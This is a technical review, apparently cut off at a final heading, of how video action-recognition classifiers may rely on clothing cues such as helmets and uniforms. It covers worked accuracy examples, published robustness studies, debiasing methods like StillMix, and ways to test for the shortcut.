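| *Robot Control Gestures (RoCoG)* | Civilian clothes, camouflage | Gesture label | None in the description or the paper's abstract | Contrast, outline or unfamiliar pattern; a cue if training is unbalanced |
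| University of Texas at Austin | Bare arms, solid sleeves and gloves, camouflage | Arm segmentation, gesture label | None on the project page | Contrast, coverage or unfamiliar pattern |
| Foteinos and colleagues | Casual clothes only | Gesture label | None | None tested |
| Cui and colleagues | Bare hands, four gloves | Hand pose | Larger errors with gloves | Coverage, outline and unfamiliar appearance, not separated |
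| *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* | Coats, other clothes, textures | Body pose | Strongest for items that cover the body | Coverage; perhaps unfamiliar texture |
| *Pose Estimation for Human Wearing Loose-Fitting Clothes* | Loose clothes | Body pose | Estimates differed from the reference | Coverage |
| *Foreground Detection in Camouflaged Scenes* | Clothes similar to the background | Person segmentation | No comparison with ordinary clothes | Contrast |
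| *UAV-Human* | Hats, clothing colour and style | Clothing labels | Not an effect on actions | None tested |

None of the measured effects shows that a model used clothing as a cue to an action. Pose results could hardly show this, because the correct output is a position, not an action that might go with a garment. The robot datasets don't test it either, because a soldier wears the same uniform to signal "halt" and "advance", so camouflage doesn't help to tell the two commands apart. The same is probably true in practice. For a robot that only has to recognise commands, hidden fingers, poor contrast and unfamiliar gear are therefore more obvious risks than a learned link between a uniform and a particular command.

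For a general action classifier, by contrast, uniforms and helmets probably correlate with some labels, such as marching and cycling. We can't infer from the evidence on gloves and coats how strongly such a classifier relies on a helmet. A helmet leaves most of a cyclist's body visible, including the legs, so it could change the predicted action while having almost no effect on a pose estimate.

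## How does reliance on clothing affect accuracy in new places and later years?

How much a helmet can mislead an action classifier depends on how well helmets predicted the label in training and how well they predict it afterwards. Neither seems to have been measured for a real classifier, but a constructed example shows how the two combine.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cycling from walking, and each action makes up half of the clips. In the training videos, 90% of cyclists and 10% of walkers wear helmets, so classifying by helmet alone is correct 90% of the time. Classifying by movement alone is correct only 80% of the time, because many of the people are far away or partly hidden. Within each action, movement is equally likely to be misleading whether or not the person wears a helmet.

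The weight of each cue is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

headgear: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

movement: ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The most accurate classifier always gives the label associated with the headgear, even when the movement points to a different one, because headgear has the larger weight. This classifier scores 90% on videos like those it was trained on, while one that uses only movement scores 80%. A developer who compared them on an in-distribution test would therefore choose the one that relies on headgear.

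If the developer then installs the headgear classifier in a city where 60% of cyclists and 40% of walkers wear helmets, headgear matches the action only 60% of the time. The classifier therefore scores 60%, while the motion-only classifier still scores 80%. The loss comes from clips in which headgear and motion indicate different actions. These made up 26% of the training clips, and following the headgear was right in 69% of them. In the new city, they make up 44% of clips, and following the headgear is right in only 27% of them.

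This happens because movement was the weaker cue in training. If movement had indicated the right action 95% of the time, its log-odds would have been ln 19, and the best classifier would have followed movement in both cities. Better video can therefore protect against a change in clothing, even if helmets are just as strongly correlated with cycling. However, a real classifier may not learn the best rule, and could rely on helmets even where movement is more reliable if helmets are easier to learn.

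### Forecasting the effect of a change in clothing

A developer who knows how accurate a classifier is for people in different clothes can estimate its accuracy in a place where people dress differently:

overall accuracy = sum over clothing groups of (group share × group accuracy)

The groups should combine clothing with the action, as the four groups in the table do. If we divided people only by whether they wore a helmet, each group would make up half of the clips in both cities, and the shares would not show the change.

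| Group | Share in training (%) | Share in new city (%) | Accuracy, follows helmets (%) | Accuracy, motion only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists with helmets | 45 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Cyclists without helmets | 5 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Walkers with helmets | 5 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Walkers without helmets | 45 | 30 | 100 | 80 |

The classifier that follows helmets is 90% accurate overall with the group shares from training and 60% accurate with the new shares. The motion-only classifier is 80% accurate with either, because its accuracy is the same in every group.

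The formula also separates a change in who wears what from a change within the groups:

change in accuracy = sum of (new share − old share) × old accuracy + sum of new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

Suppose the developer tests the classifier in the new city and measures 52% accuracy instead of the forecast 60%. Accuracy has fallen by 38 points, and the different group shares explain 30 of them. The other 8 come from lower accuracy within groups, perhaps because the streets are darker or the local helmets have an unfamiliar shape.

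The forecast is least certain for rare combinations of clothing and action. A test set of 1,000 clips similar to the training data would contain only about 50 cyclists without helmets. If a classifier got about half of them right, the standard error of that group's accuracy would be about 7 percentage points. This error affects the forecast more in the new city, where the group makes up a larger share of the clips. For a garment that nobody wore in the old clips, the forecast has no group accuracy to use.

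### New people, places and viewpoints

Published tests of classifiers in new conditions rarely record clothing, so we can't apply the formula to them. The dataset UCF101-DS comes closer than most, because some of its clips show people in costume. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues collected its 4,708 clips by searching YouTube for UCF101 actions together with terms such as "at night", "underwater" or "costume". They tested a convolutional network and the transformer MViT, and concluded that these models are not typically robust to such changes (*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, 2023).

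The "actor" category has 420 clips, but it combines costumes with animals and toys. Dogs and toys have different bodies from people and move differently, so accuracy on the whole category would not measure the effect of a costume. Schiappa and colleagues mention ethnicity, age, scenery, occlusion and playback speed when they compare the two models on particular kinds of change, but they do not mention this category. People also tend to wear costumes at parties and parades, so the setting and lighting probably changed along with the clothes.

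There is also less evidence than the number of clips suggests. All 4,708 clips come from 536 videos, and one haircut video supplied 76 of them. MViT recognised the action in 32 of those 76 and the convolutional network in 18, although the clips presumably show the same people in the same clothes. The categories for ethnicity and age have only about 50 clips each, so a few videos could determine their results.

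Another experiment in the paper gives indirect evidence about which classifiers a change in clothing might affect most. The researchers disturbed the timing of ordinary test clips, for example by shuffling, reversing or freezing frames. On Kinetics-400, six models kept between 93% and 97% of their original accuracy on average. On Something-Something V2, where the reverse of an action is often another action, four models kept only 48% to 78%. The Kinetics models evidently depended little on the correct order of frames. Clothing could therefore influence them more, though scenery, objects and posture could equally explain their accuracy.

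RoCoG-v2, the second version of the robot gesture dataset, is used to test how well models trained on simulated people recognize the gestures of real ones. Reddy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Action Recognition*, rendered almost 107,000 videos of seven army gestures. The simulated people in the first version wore either civilian clothes or camouflage, but the researchers don't list clothing among the new simulator's settings. For the real videos, they filmed ten people in varied clothing at two outdoor locations, using a drone that was either on the ground or hovering above.

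The table shows accuracy on real videos for models trained on other kinds of video and for models trained on real videos from the same viewpoint. Guessing would give about 14%.

| Training and test videos | I3D (%) | I3D, same kind of training video (%) | X3D (%) | X3D, same kind of training video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground to real ground | 80.3 | 83.0 | 75.3 | 87.0 |
| Simulated air to real air | 48.0 | 68.1 | 34.5 | 70.3 |
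| Real ground to real air | 52.4 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 70.3 |
| Simulated ground to real air | 41.1 | 68.1 | 34.1 | 70.3 |

In ground-level video, I3D did almost as well after training on simulated people as after training on real ones, even though clothes, faces, scenery and picture quality all differed. But the simulated training set had 44,510 videos and the real one only 204, so the extra data may have made up for some of the difference. Every model was also pretrained on Kinetics-400, so its training already included real people in ordinary clothes.

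The simulated characters all perform every gesture, so clothing doesn't help a classifier tell the gestures apart. The small loss of accuracy on the ground suggests that unfamiliar clothes alone did little harm, but we can't conclude the same for a classifier trained on helmeted cyclists.

Accuracy drops more on aerial videos, and viewpoint is a more likely cause than clothing. Models trained on real ground videos had not seen the test people before in either view, yet they were much less accurate on the aerial videos. The aerial camera was also further away, at 15 metres instead of 10. Some errors depended on the gestures themselves, since the models often confused "move forward" with "move in reverse" in every setting. The test set has only four people in 100 ground videos and 91 aerial videos, and accuracy could differ by many points between repeated training runs, so an effect of clothing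 would be hard to detect.

### Is a "texture" test a clothing test?

In *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021), Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues examined whether models that classify competitive dives rely on texture. They trained models on ordinary Diving48 clips, then tested them on altered versions. One version blurred the background but left the diver visible. Another, which they called "texture", kept the original background but covered the diver with a plain rectangle in each frame.

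Covering the diver also covers the swimsuit. The experiment therefore measures what a model can get from the pool and the spectators, not from clothing. The researchers summarise each result with a robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = accuracy on the altered clips / accuracy on the ordinary clips

In the constructed example, the classifier that relies on helmets has a ratio of 60 / 90, or 0.67, when moved to the new city. The dive classifiers had far lower ratios. The table shows two models that each scored 50.07% on ordinary clips, with accuracies calculated from the published ratios. ConvLSTM is a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries information from each to the next.

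| Model | Ordinary clips (%) | Diver on a blurred background (%) | Diver covered (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional network | 50.1 | 11.7 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| ConvLSTM | 50.1 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 2.1 |

Both models did better than guessing when a rectangle covered the diver, which Broomé and colleagues interpret as evidence of bias towards the background. But the rectangle follows the diver and changes shape when the diver tucks or stretches, so it reveals part of the movement, which could account for some of the 9.6%. The drop on blurred backgrounds is as hard to interpret as the 32-point drop that Li and colleagues found on replaced backgrounds. Blurring also hides the board and the water, which may help in judging how far the diver has turned.

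The paper's conclusion that recurrent networks are more robust is also uncertain. In the experiments where all models had about the same number of parameters, the 3D network was the most robust overall. None of the models was pretrained, so the results may not apply to the much larger pretrained models now in use.

Broomé and colleagues also point out that videos from the same competition venue can appear in both the training and test sets of Diving48. An ordinary Diving48 score therefore doesn't measure a model's accuracy on dives at a new pool. If the same teams compete at a venue throughout an event, the score may not measure the model's accuracy on divers in new swimsuits either.

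Their other experiment more closely resembles a change of clothes. They generated short videos in which a small square traces a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle, and trained models to name the path. They then replaced the square with a handwritten digit. Accuracy dropped, even though the object's appearance had never predicted the path and so no model could have learned it as a cue. The drop was smaller for the recurrent network and the transformer than for the 3D network. When the background also contained random noise, all the models did badly. Unfamiliar appearance can therefore lower accuracy even when a model hasn't learned to link appearance to the label, though a digit on a black screen is very different from a person in a new coat.

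### What happens when a classifier can't see the clothes?

If changing correlations between clothing and actions cause much of the accuracy loss in new settings, a classifier that receives only motion should lose less accuracy. In *Motion representations for privacy-aware cross-domain action recognition*, Benschop, van Gemert and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology tested motion-only classifiers across datasets, using optical flow, sometimes together with motion history images. In these images, a pixel brightens when something moves there and then gradually fades, leaving a rough silhouette of recent movement.

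One test uses 12 actions that occur in both HMDB51 and UCF101. The models trained on labelled clips from one dataset and unlabelled clips from a second, then classified clips from the second.

| Model | Input | HMDB51 to UCF101 (%) | UCF101 to HMDB51 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | Ordinary frames | 85.47 | 76.20 |
| I3D | Optical flow | 91.60 | 82.84 |
| I3D | Flow and motion history | 93.36 | 83.89 |

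The model with optical flow scored more than six points higher in both directions, which fits the idea that appearance transfers less well than movement. But the two models, R(2+1)D and I3D, also differ in design and training. In a separate comparison, adding written action names to the flow model's training raised its accuracy by 3.5 points in one direction and 1.1 in the other, so training differences can account for a good part of a six-point lead. The two datasets also differ in much more than clothing, since HMDB51 includes film scenes with different cameras, lighting, editing and places.

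In a second test, Benschop and colleagues trained the models on a few labelled clips from the new dataset. With eight clips per action, the flow model scored 77.63% on UCF101 and the frame-based model scored 71.72%. With 16, they were about level, at 81.13% and 81.28%. The frame-based model may have needed the extra clips to learn which clothes, objects and places go with each action in the new dataset. But the researchers kept most of the flow model fixed during this training, which could also have limited its improvement.

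Removing appearance can reduce accuracy overall. When neither model had been trained on the new datasets, the flow model scored 30.65% on HMDB51 and 52.2% on UCF101. TC-CLIP, which uses ordinary frames and benefits from CLIP's training on images and text, scored 56.0% and 85.4%. Some of what it learned from appearance evidently remained useful in the new datasets. Benschop and colleagues give the example of playing a guitar and playing a sitar, which involve almost the same movements but different instruments.

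The study also measures how closely clothing goes with the action in a dataset, which is rarely done. It uses 515 annotated HMDB51 videos, in which one label records how much the clothing covers (long sleeves and trousers, short sleeves or shorts, or half-naked). The researchers tested how well this label could be predicted from various sources. The table gives the average F1 score over the categories (maximum 1), with skin colour for comparison.

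| Prediction based on | Clothing coverage | Skin colour |
|---|---|---|
| Most common category only | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Action label only | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary frames | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Optical flow (I3D) | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Knowing the action nearly doubled the score for clothing coverage but didn't help with skin colour. Since an association works in both directions, coverage must also carry some information about the action, so a classifier could use clothing as a shortcut more easily than skin colour in these videos. This may be one reason not to expect Băltărețu and colleagues' weak skin-tone results to carry over to clothes. The figures don't show that any classifier uses this shortcut, and "long sleeves" could mean a uniform, a suit or a pyjama top.

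Optical flow scored only slightly higher on clothing coverage than the action label alone. A model that recognises swimming from the strokes can also be used to predict that the swimmer isn't wearing a coat, so some information about clothing is unavoidable. But a change of swimsuit is much less likely to affect the action the flow model predicts.

### Do classifiers get worse as clothing changes over time?

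No published test seems to isolate the effect of changing clothes on action recognition between years or seasons, or before and after a change of uniform. The closest evidence comes from *Rescaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2021), which extended a 2018 dataset of videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking at home. Two years after the original recordings, 16 of the 32 participants filmed themselves again, and five new people joined them.

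Models trained only on the 2018 videos were significantly less accurate on the new ones. Adding new videos to the training data helped, but the benefit levelled off after about half of them had been added. Damen and colleagues attribute the gap to a combination of changes: eight of the returning participants had moved house, the new camera stabilised the picture, and objects had worn out or changed places. A competition report, *EPIC-KITCHENS-100 Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Challenge for Action Recognition 2022* (2022), illustrates the gap with clips of someone cutting an onion, which look quite different in the earlier and later videos.

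Damen and colleagues don't list clothing among the changes, though it surely changed too. A forehead camera films mainly the hands and forearms, so sleeves would appear in the video, but a jacket or a hat hardly would. The labels may also have become harder to predict. In 2018, participants described their actions while the video kept playing, and often missed short ones such as turning on a tap. For the new videos, they could pause, which produced many more labels for short actions. A model could therefore do worse on the later videos even if nothing in the kitchens had changed.

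*SADA* (2023), a study of finding actions in long videos, criticises this test because it doesn't show which kitchens actually changed. It instead separates kitchens with black counters from the rest, so that the main difference is known. Researchers could do the same with clothing, for example by training on people with bare arms and testing on people in long sleeves. The leading entry in *EPIC-KITCHENS-100 Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Challenge* (2023) named both the verb and the object correctly in 30.14% of the later clips, but the leaderboard has no matching score for 2018 clips, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost over time.

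Drift over time due to clothing is therefore predicted from the mechanism but has not been measured. In the constructed example, suppose that helmets agree with the action 90% of the time at first and three percentage points less each year. The accuracy of the classifier that follows helmets would fall below that of the motion-only classifier in the fourth year and reach 60% in the tenth. A developer who kept using the original test clips would still measure 90% every year, because the clothing in those clips stays the same.

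A new uniform could reduce accuracy more abruptly. Suppose a classifier labels people as marching only if they wear a certain uniform, which 90% of people marching and 10% of everyone else wear. If the two groups are equally common, the classifier is 90% accurate. If an army then switches to a uniform the classifier doesn't recognise, it will label nobody as marching and its accuracy will fall to 50%. This is an extreme case, because a new uniform usually resembles the old one and a real classifier would probably also use the straight ranks and the movement.

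If a classifier has learned to associate bare arms with running, its accuracy might fall each winter and recover in spring, and a test filmed only in summer would miss the problem. A worn lens or a new camera would probably lower accuracy for people in all kinds of clothes. If the clothes people wore for each action changed, overall accuracy would fall, but accuracy for each combination of clothing and action would stay about the same.

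## Can training make a classifier ignore clothing?

If developers expect people to dress differently where a classifier will be used, they can try to train it not to rely on clothing. Researchers have mostly tried to reduce reliance on the background, because scenery is easier to remove from a video than clothing. Some of their methods target everything visible in a single frame, including clothing, and a few researchers have changed the clothes themselves.

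### New backgrounds, same clothes

ActorCutMix and FAME cut people or moving regions out of training clips and put other images behind them. A cyclist may appear in a kitchen, so the road no longer helps to predict "cycling". The helmet still helps, because it stays on the cyclist's head. A classifier trained this way could therefore rely on the helmet instead of the road.

Li and colleagues trained Swin-T on Kinetics-400 with each method and with their own method, StillMix. In the table, SCUBA clips show the person on a new background, and SCUFO clips show a single frame from a SCUBA clip. The last column covers clips in which a motionless figure from another action appears beside the moving person. Each row comes from a single training run.

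| Training method | Original clips (%) | SCUBA (%) | SCUFO (%) | Contrasted (%) | Still figure added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.95 | 41.74 | 18.17 | 25.93 | 25.25 |
| ActorCutMix | 73.97 | 45.70 | 19.39 | 28.64 | 29.02 |
| FAME | 73.81 | 48.79 | 21.27 | 30.03 | 29.50 |
| StillMix | 73.86 | 44.10 | 5.51 | 39.41 | 30.77 |

FAME raised accuracy on new backgrounds by seven points, but it also raised accuracy on frozen clips by three points. Li and colleagues conclude that the model improved partly by relying more on the person's static appearance.

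The Kinetics-400 figures only weakly support this. Swin-T also recognised frozen versions of 38% of the SCUBA clips it got right, both with and without FAME. The model seems to have become better at recognising people on strange backgrounds, whether or not they moved. The evidence is stronger on HMDB51, where this share rose from 37% to 42% with FAME, and three-quarters of the gain came from clips that the model could also recognise when frozen. FAME did not reduce Swin-T's ability to name the action from a motionless person on either dataset.

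### Blending still frames into moving clips

StillMix doesn't require anyone to separate the clothes from the movement. Li and colleagues first train a reference network R to predict the label of each clip from one random frame:

L_ref = (1/N) × sum of ℓ(R(zᵢ), yᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the frame from clip i, yᵢ is the clip's label, ℓ is the loss and N is the number of clips. A single frame contains no movement, so R can learn only from static cues, such as the helmet in a cycling clip.

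They then run R on the training frames and note p(z), the probability it gives to its preferred label for frame z. The frames with the highest values form a bank:

S = {z : p(z) ≥ p_τ}

A frame enters the bank if R's confidence passes the cutoff p_τ, a chosen percentile, even if R's prediction is wrong. A clear picture of a helmeted rider would probably qualify.

Finally, they take a frame z from the bank, repeat it T times to match the length of a training clip x, and blend the two:

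x̃ = λx + (1 − λ) × Tile(z, T), with ỹ = y

The random number λ sets how visible each picture is. If x shows a violinist, the result might show them playing behind a transparent, motionless cyclist, and the label is still "playing violin". The cyclist's helmet now appears in a clip that has nothing to do with cycling, so helmets become a weaker predictor of the label "cycling".

Keeping the video's original label matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues blended the labels in the same proportion as the pictures, the contrasted accuracy of TSM on HMDB51 fell from 42.05% to 19.44%. Choosing the still frames at random instead of with the reference network lowered it only to 41.86%. Most of the benefit for this model therefore came from adding still pictures and ignoring their labels.

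StillMix cut Swin-T's accuracy on frozen Kinetics-400 clips from 18.17% to 5.51%, while lowering its accuracy on original clips by only 0.09 points. The method did far less for UniFormerV2, the most accurate model Li and colleagues tested, whose accuracy on frozen clips fell from 43.98% to 43.24%. They say fine-tuning on small datasets can't substantially correct the static bias this model inherited from CLIP. But Kinetics-400 is not small, so the bias may be harder to correct than their explanation implies.

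### Does failing on frozen clips mean using movement?

Swin-T's contrasted accuracy rose by 13.5 points with StillMix. Only 2.4 of those points came from recognising more of the moving clips. The other 11.1 came from failing more often on frozen versions of clips it recognised when they moved.

A model could fail on frozen clips without making better use of movement. StillMix trains a model to ignore pictures that stay still, but a real helmet moves with the rider's head. The model could therefore learn to rely on the helmet whenever something is moving. It would then score poorly on SCUFO's frozen clips and still classify a pedestrian in a helmet as a cyclist.

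Another training method shows that this worry is not just theoretical. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, trained a model on each clip together with a frozen copy. They rewarded it for naming the action in the moving clip and penalised it for naming the action in the frozen one:

L = CE(moving, y) − w × CE(frozen, y)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and w is the weight of the penalty. With this loss alone, the model still learned which static cues go with which labels. It kept the penalty low by confidently giving frozen clips a wrong label. Such a model could have an excellent SCUFO score even though it had learned to associate helmets with cycling.

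Fioresi and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the model to give every label the same probability when nothing moves, and another that makes it less sensitive to small changes in frozen clips. They report that the combined result on the HMDB51 versions of SCUBA and SCUFO improved by more than 12 points. These terms stop the model from switching to a confident wrong label, but they don't prevent it from using the helmet when something moves.

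Accuracy on original clips barely changed with StillMix, but this result is also ambiguous. Static cues are very useful on Kinetics-400, where Li and colleagues cite a network that reached 70.60% accuracy from three frames per video. If Swin-T had stopped using these cues, its accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat unless movement could replace them. It may have learned more about movement, or it may still use appearance in ordinary clips.

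Tests with movement in every clip avoid part of this problem. In one, Swin-T had to pick the label of a moving figure over that of a still figure beside it, and StillMix raised its accuracy from 72.83% to 85.51%. But the still figure closely resembles the still pictures in StillMix's training clips, so the test measures what the model was trained to do. The gain was 2.3 points on ARAS, which has real clips in rare scenes. On Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters more, TSM gained 1.2 points. These smaller gains are better evidence of useful motion features, although another blending method, VideoMix, gained 0.7 points on Something-Something V2.

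Blending is also limited because it can add a helmet to a clip but can't remove one. In the constructed example, 90% of cyclists and 10% of walkers wear helmets. If a quarter of the clips receive a still frame with a helmet, and the classifier can't tell the added helmets from real ones, seeing a helmet favours cycling by about 2.8 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Seeing no helmet still favours walking by 9 to 1, so the best classifier would still label bareheaded cyclists as walkers.

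### Separating motion features from static ones

Kobayashi and colleagues tried to make a model's motion features statistically independent of its static ones. They trained two streams side by side. The main stream, a TimeSformer, received ordinary clips. The static stream either processed each frame separately and averaged the results, or received clips with shuffled or repeated frames, which contain little useful motion.

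To measure dependence, they use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It compares two sets of similarities among the clips in a training batch. If pairs of clips that look alike to the static stream also tend to look alike to the main stream, the two sets of features are dependent. A common estimate for a batch of m clips is

HSIC = (1 / (m − 1)²) × sum over i and j of K̃ᵢⱼ × L̃ᵢⱼ

K̃ᵢⱼ is the similarity of clips i and j in the static features, and L̃ᵢⱼ is their similarity in the main stream's features, both adjusted so that their averages are zero. With suitable measures of similarity, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are independent, so unlike an ordinary correlation, HSIC can also detect nonlinear relationships.

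Training updates the main stream to lower HSIC and the static stream to raise it. The table shows the results on the HAT swap test, which puts a person from a video of one action on the background from a video of another. Temporal-32 contains the 32 Kinetics classes from Temporal-50.

| Dataset | Static stream | Original clips (%) | Person's action (%) | Background's action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
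| Temporal-32 | None | 80.9 | 9.61 | 36.3 |
| Temporal-32 | Separate frames | 76.8 | 16.1 | 33.7 |
| Temporal-32 | Shuffled or repeated frames | 74.5 | 16.1 | 30.7 |
| UCF101 | None | 91.8 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| UCF101 | Separate frames | 88.9 | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| UCF101 | Shuffled or repeated frames | 91.3 | 25.7 | 25.7 |

Both versions named the person's action more often, but their ordinary accuracy fell by four to six points on Temporal-32 and by up to three on UCF101. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried training the main stream to be bad at recognising places, which further reduced its reliance on the background in some settings.

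A low HSIC doesn't guarantee low static bias. The Temporal-32 version with the lowest HSIC, 0.000274, kept 73.5% of its accuracy when the people were missing from the picture, while a version with more than twice that HSIC kept only 66.5%. The HSIC estimates are probably noisy, because each batch had only 13 or 17 clips.

Full independence would also conflict with the task. Both streams learn to predict the same labels, so if both succeed, their features must be related. Cycling clips will tend to resemble one another in each stream, even if one stream uses only pedalling and the other only helmets. Independence among clips with the same label, the condition that Veitch and colleagues derive for an invariant classifier, would fit the aim better. The HAT results also don't show how much the method reduced reliance on clothing, because the swap test counts clothes as part of the person.

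### Training on edges

MoExDA, by Sugimoto and colleagues, adds a stream that receives only edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. The network also passes information between the edge stream and the stream for ordinary frames, by giving the features h of one stream the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the other:

h_new = ((h_edge − μ_edge) / σ_edge) × σ_ordinary + μ_ordinary

An edge feature of 7, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, lies one standard deviation above the mean. If the ordinary stream has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, the new value is 24, which is one standard deviation above that stream's mean.

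On 50 Kinetics classes, a network trained on ordinary frames without MoExDA kept 83.66% of its accuracy when the people were removed. One of the MoExDA edge streams kept 69.48%, but training on edges alone had already lowered the figure to 73.43%. When the background was removed instead, the MoExDA stream kept 22.54% of its accuracy, compared with 29.39% for the ordinary-frame network. The MoExDA stream therefore relied less on the background but did not get better at recognising the person.

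Edge images also seem poorly suited to removing clothing cues. They drop plain colour, so red and blue jerseys could look much the same, but they keep the outline of a helmet and the boundaries in a camouflage print. MoExDA changes which static cues the model receives, but gives it no new way to use movement. Each stream processes the frames separately and combines the results at the end, so it can't learn from their order.

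### Asking the model to watch the person

Users of a large video-language model often can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. The best prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried on GPT-4o mini told the model to ignore where the video takes place and to answer only from the person's movements. Compared with a neutral question, this prompt raised the share of swap clips in which the model named the person's action by 7.56 points and lowered the share in which it named the background's action by 9.85 points.

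The effect varied erratically with the wording. Another prompt also asked the model to answer based only on the person's physical actions, without background information, but it improved the two shares by only 0.41 and 1.14 points. If the model had followed the instruction, two prompts with nearly the same meaning should have worked about equally well. Adding "a video of a human" to each answer choice lowered the background's share by 4.75 points, but it also lowered the person's share by 5.21 points.

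None of the prompts told the model to ignore clothing. A user could easily add that instruction, but the swap test couldn't show whether it worked.

### Changing the clothes in the training clips

Clothing randomisation directly targets the association between clothing and action by showing the classifier the same movement in different garments, chosen regardless of the action. Unlike StillMix, it can remove a helmet as well as add one.

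In the constructed example, suppose a developer redresses a random share r of the training clips so that half of them show helmets, whatever the action. Helmets then match the action in this share of all clips:

0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.5 × r

Movement predicts the action correctly 80% of the time, so it becomes a stronger cue than helmets once more than a quarter of the clips are redressed. When half are redressed, helmets match the action only 70% of the time, and the best classifier follows movement wherever the two cues disagree. A real classifier might need more redressed clips if helmets are easier to learn than pedalling.

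In *Synthetic Humans for Action Recognition from Unseen Viewpoints*, Varol, Laptev and colleagues (2019) randomised clothing in synthetic training videos for an action classifier. They estimated people's 3D movements from real videos and applied them to virtual bodies with random clothing textures, body shapes and lighting. They rendered each movement from eight directions and gave the new clips the original action labels.

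Adding these clips to real training videos helped most when the model was tested on a different camera angle. On NTU RGB+D, a set of indoor recordings of 60 actions, adding synthetic clips to real front-view videos raised accuracy from 53.6% to 69.0% on side views, but only from 86.9% to 89.7% on front views.

The random clothing probably contributed little to the gain on side views. When Varol and colleagues used only front-view synthetic clips, which presumably also had random clothing, the improvement was not consistent. However, the experiment was not designed to test a change of clothes. If people in the recordings wore the same outfit for many actions, clothing was never a useful shortcut, so randomising it would have helped little. The textures also lie on the surface of the virtual body, so they can change a shirt's print but can't add the bulk of a coat.

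Image generators can now change the clothes of real people in images. For *Human4K*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) filmed 11 performers in motion-capture suits and used a Google model to give them everyday outfits, including tracksuits, sweaters and jackets, in half of the roughly six million images. They aimed to keep each person's pose and body shape the same. Adding the dataset to existing training data reduced errors in 3D body reconstruction. One model's average error on a standard test fell from 79.0 to 70.1 mm.

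Han and colleagues say that the new outfits make models more robust to real clothing, but they don't compare training with and without the outfits. The gain could come entirely from the sharper images, more accurate positions or wider range of poses. Their models also reconstruct the body rather than name the action. For an action classifier, an outfit would have to stay the same throughout a clip, because a print that changes from frame to frame could look like movement. Cai and colleagues could keep the outfit fixed because they dressed virtual people, but they were studying gait recognition.

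### What the classifier loses

Training a classifier to ignore helmets can also lower its accuracy. In the constructed example, movement alone gives the right answer 80% of the time, so ignoring helmets is worthwhile only where they match the action less than 80% of the time, unless the developer also has to consider fairness.

Zhou and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for backgrounds. They added clips of people pasted onto photographs of unrelated places to the training data for 50 actions. Slow-Only then named the person's action in 14.73% of swap clips, up from 9.62%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.94% to 46.56%. A network that received both the whole picture and a cut-out of the person, trained without the pasted clips, scored 12.76% on swap clips and 52.15% on ordinary ones, both higher than Slow-Only trained without them. Giving the person more weight while keeping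 the background can therefore work better than removing the background. However, both of that network's inputs still showed the person's clothes.

A classifier can do without clothing more easily than held objects, which are often part of what the label means. Varol and colleagues note that body movement alone isn't enough to recognise some Kinetics actions, such as dining and holding a snake. Methods that penalise everything visible in a still frame penalise the snake as well as the handler's shirt. StillMix may paste a bicycle into a violin clip along with the rider's helmet, which weakens both as evidence of cycling. Redressing is more selective, since a developer can vary the helmet and leave the bicycle.

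## How can a classifier be tested for reliance on clothing?

The most direct test is to change a person's clothes, keep the movement the same and see whether the predicted action changes. Making such clips takes a lot of work, so a tester should first use existing videos to identify which garments the classifier could be relying on for which actions.

### Counting clothes in the training data

A tester could draw 50 random training clips from each class and record what people wear. For each garment and class, the tester would divide the share of the class's clips that show the garment by the share of all other clips that show it. If helmets appear in 45 of 50 cycling clips and in 5% of the other clips, the ratio is 18. The tester would then build matched pairs for a few garments with high ratios, plus one with a ratio near 1 for comparison.

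Testing a classifier on Kinetics-400 this way means labeling the clothing in 20,000 clips. An image model could label many of them, but people would need to check a sample, because the two networks that classified hats in *UAV-Human*'s drone footage were right only about two-thirds of the time.

The count also requires access to the training data. Băltărețu and colleagues audited only models whose training data they understood at least roughly, because they wanted their rendered clips to resemble it. If a classifier starts from CLIP, whose training images are not public, counting clothes in the action videos would miss anything the model learned from those images.

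### What single frames and ordinary test clips can show

A tester can train an image model to name the action from a single frame. Its accuracy shows how much information about the action is available without movement. Retraining it on silhouettes shows how much of that information is in the outline and posture.

Lei and colleagues made this comparison for identifying basketball players. The image model DINOv3 identified the right player in 93.09% of clips from the first full frame and in 77.23% from its silhouette. Both versions lacked the background, so surface detail such as the jersey and face probably explains most of the 16-point gap. If the labels were actions, a similar gap would be a reason to suspect reliance on clothing, but a small gap wouldn't rule it out, because a silhouette still shows the outline of a helmet.

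The tester can then split the ordinary test clips for each action by clothing. Suppose a classifier recognises 180 of 200 helmeted cyclists (90%) and 30 of 50 bareheaded ones (60%). The standard error of this difference is about 7 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the bareheaded riders may include more children, or the camera may be further from them. Comparing only riders at similar distances would remove one of these differences but not the others. The accuracy for each group is still useful for forecasting how the classifier will perform in a place where people dress differently.

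### Showing every movement in every outfit

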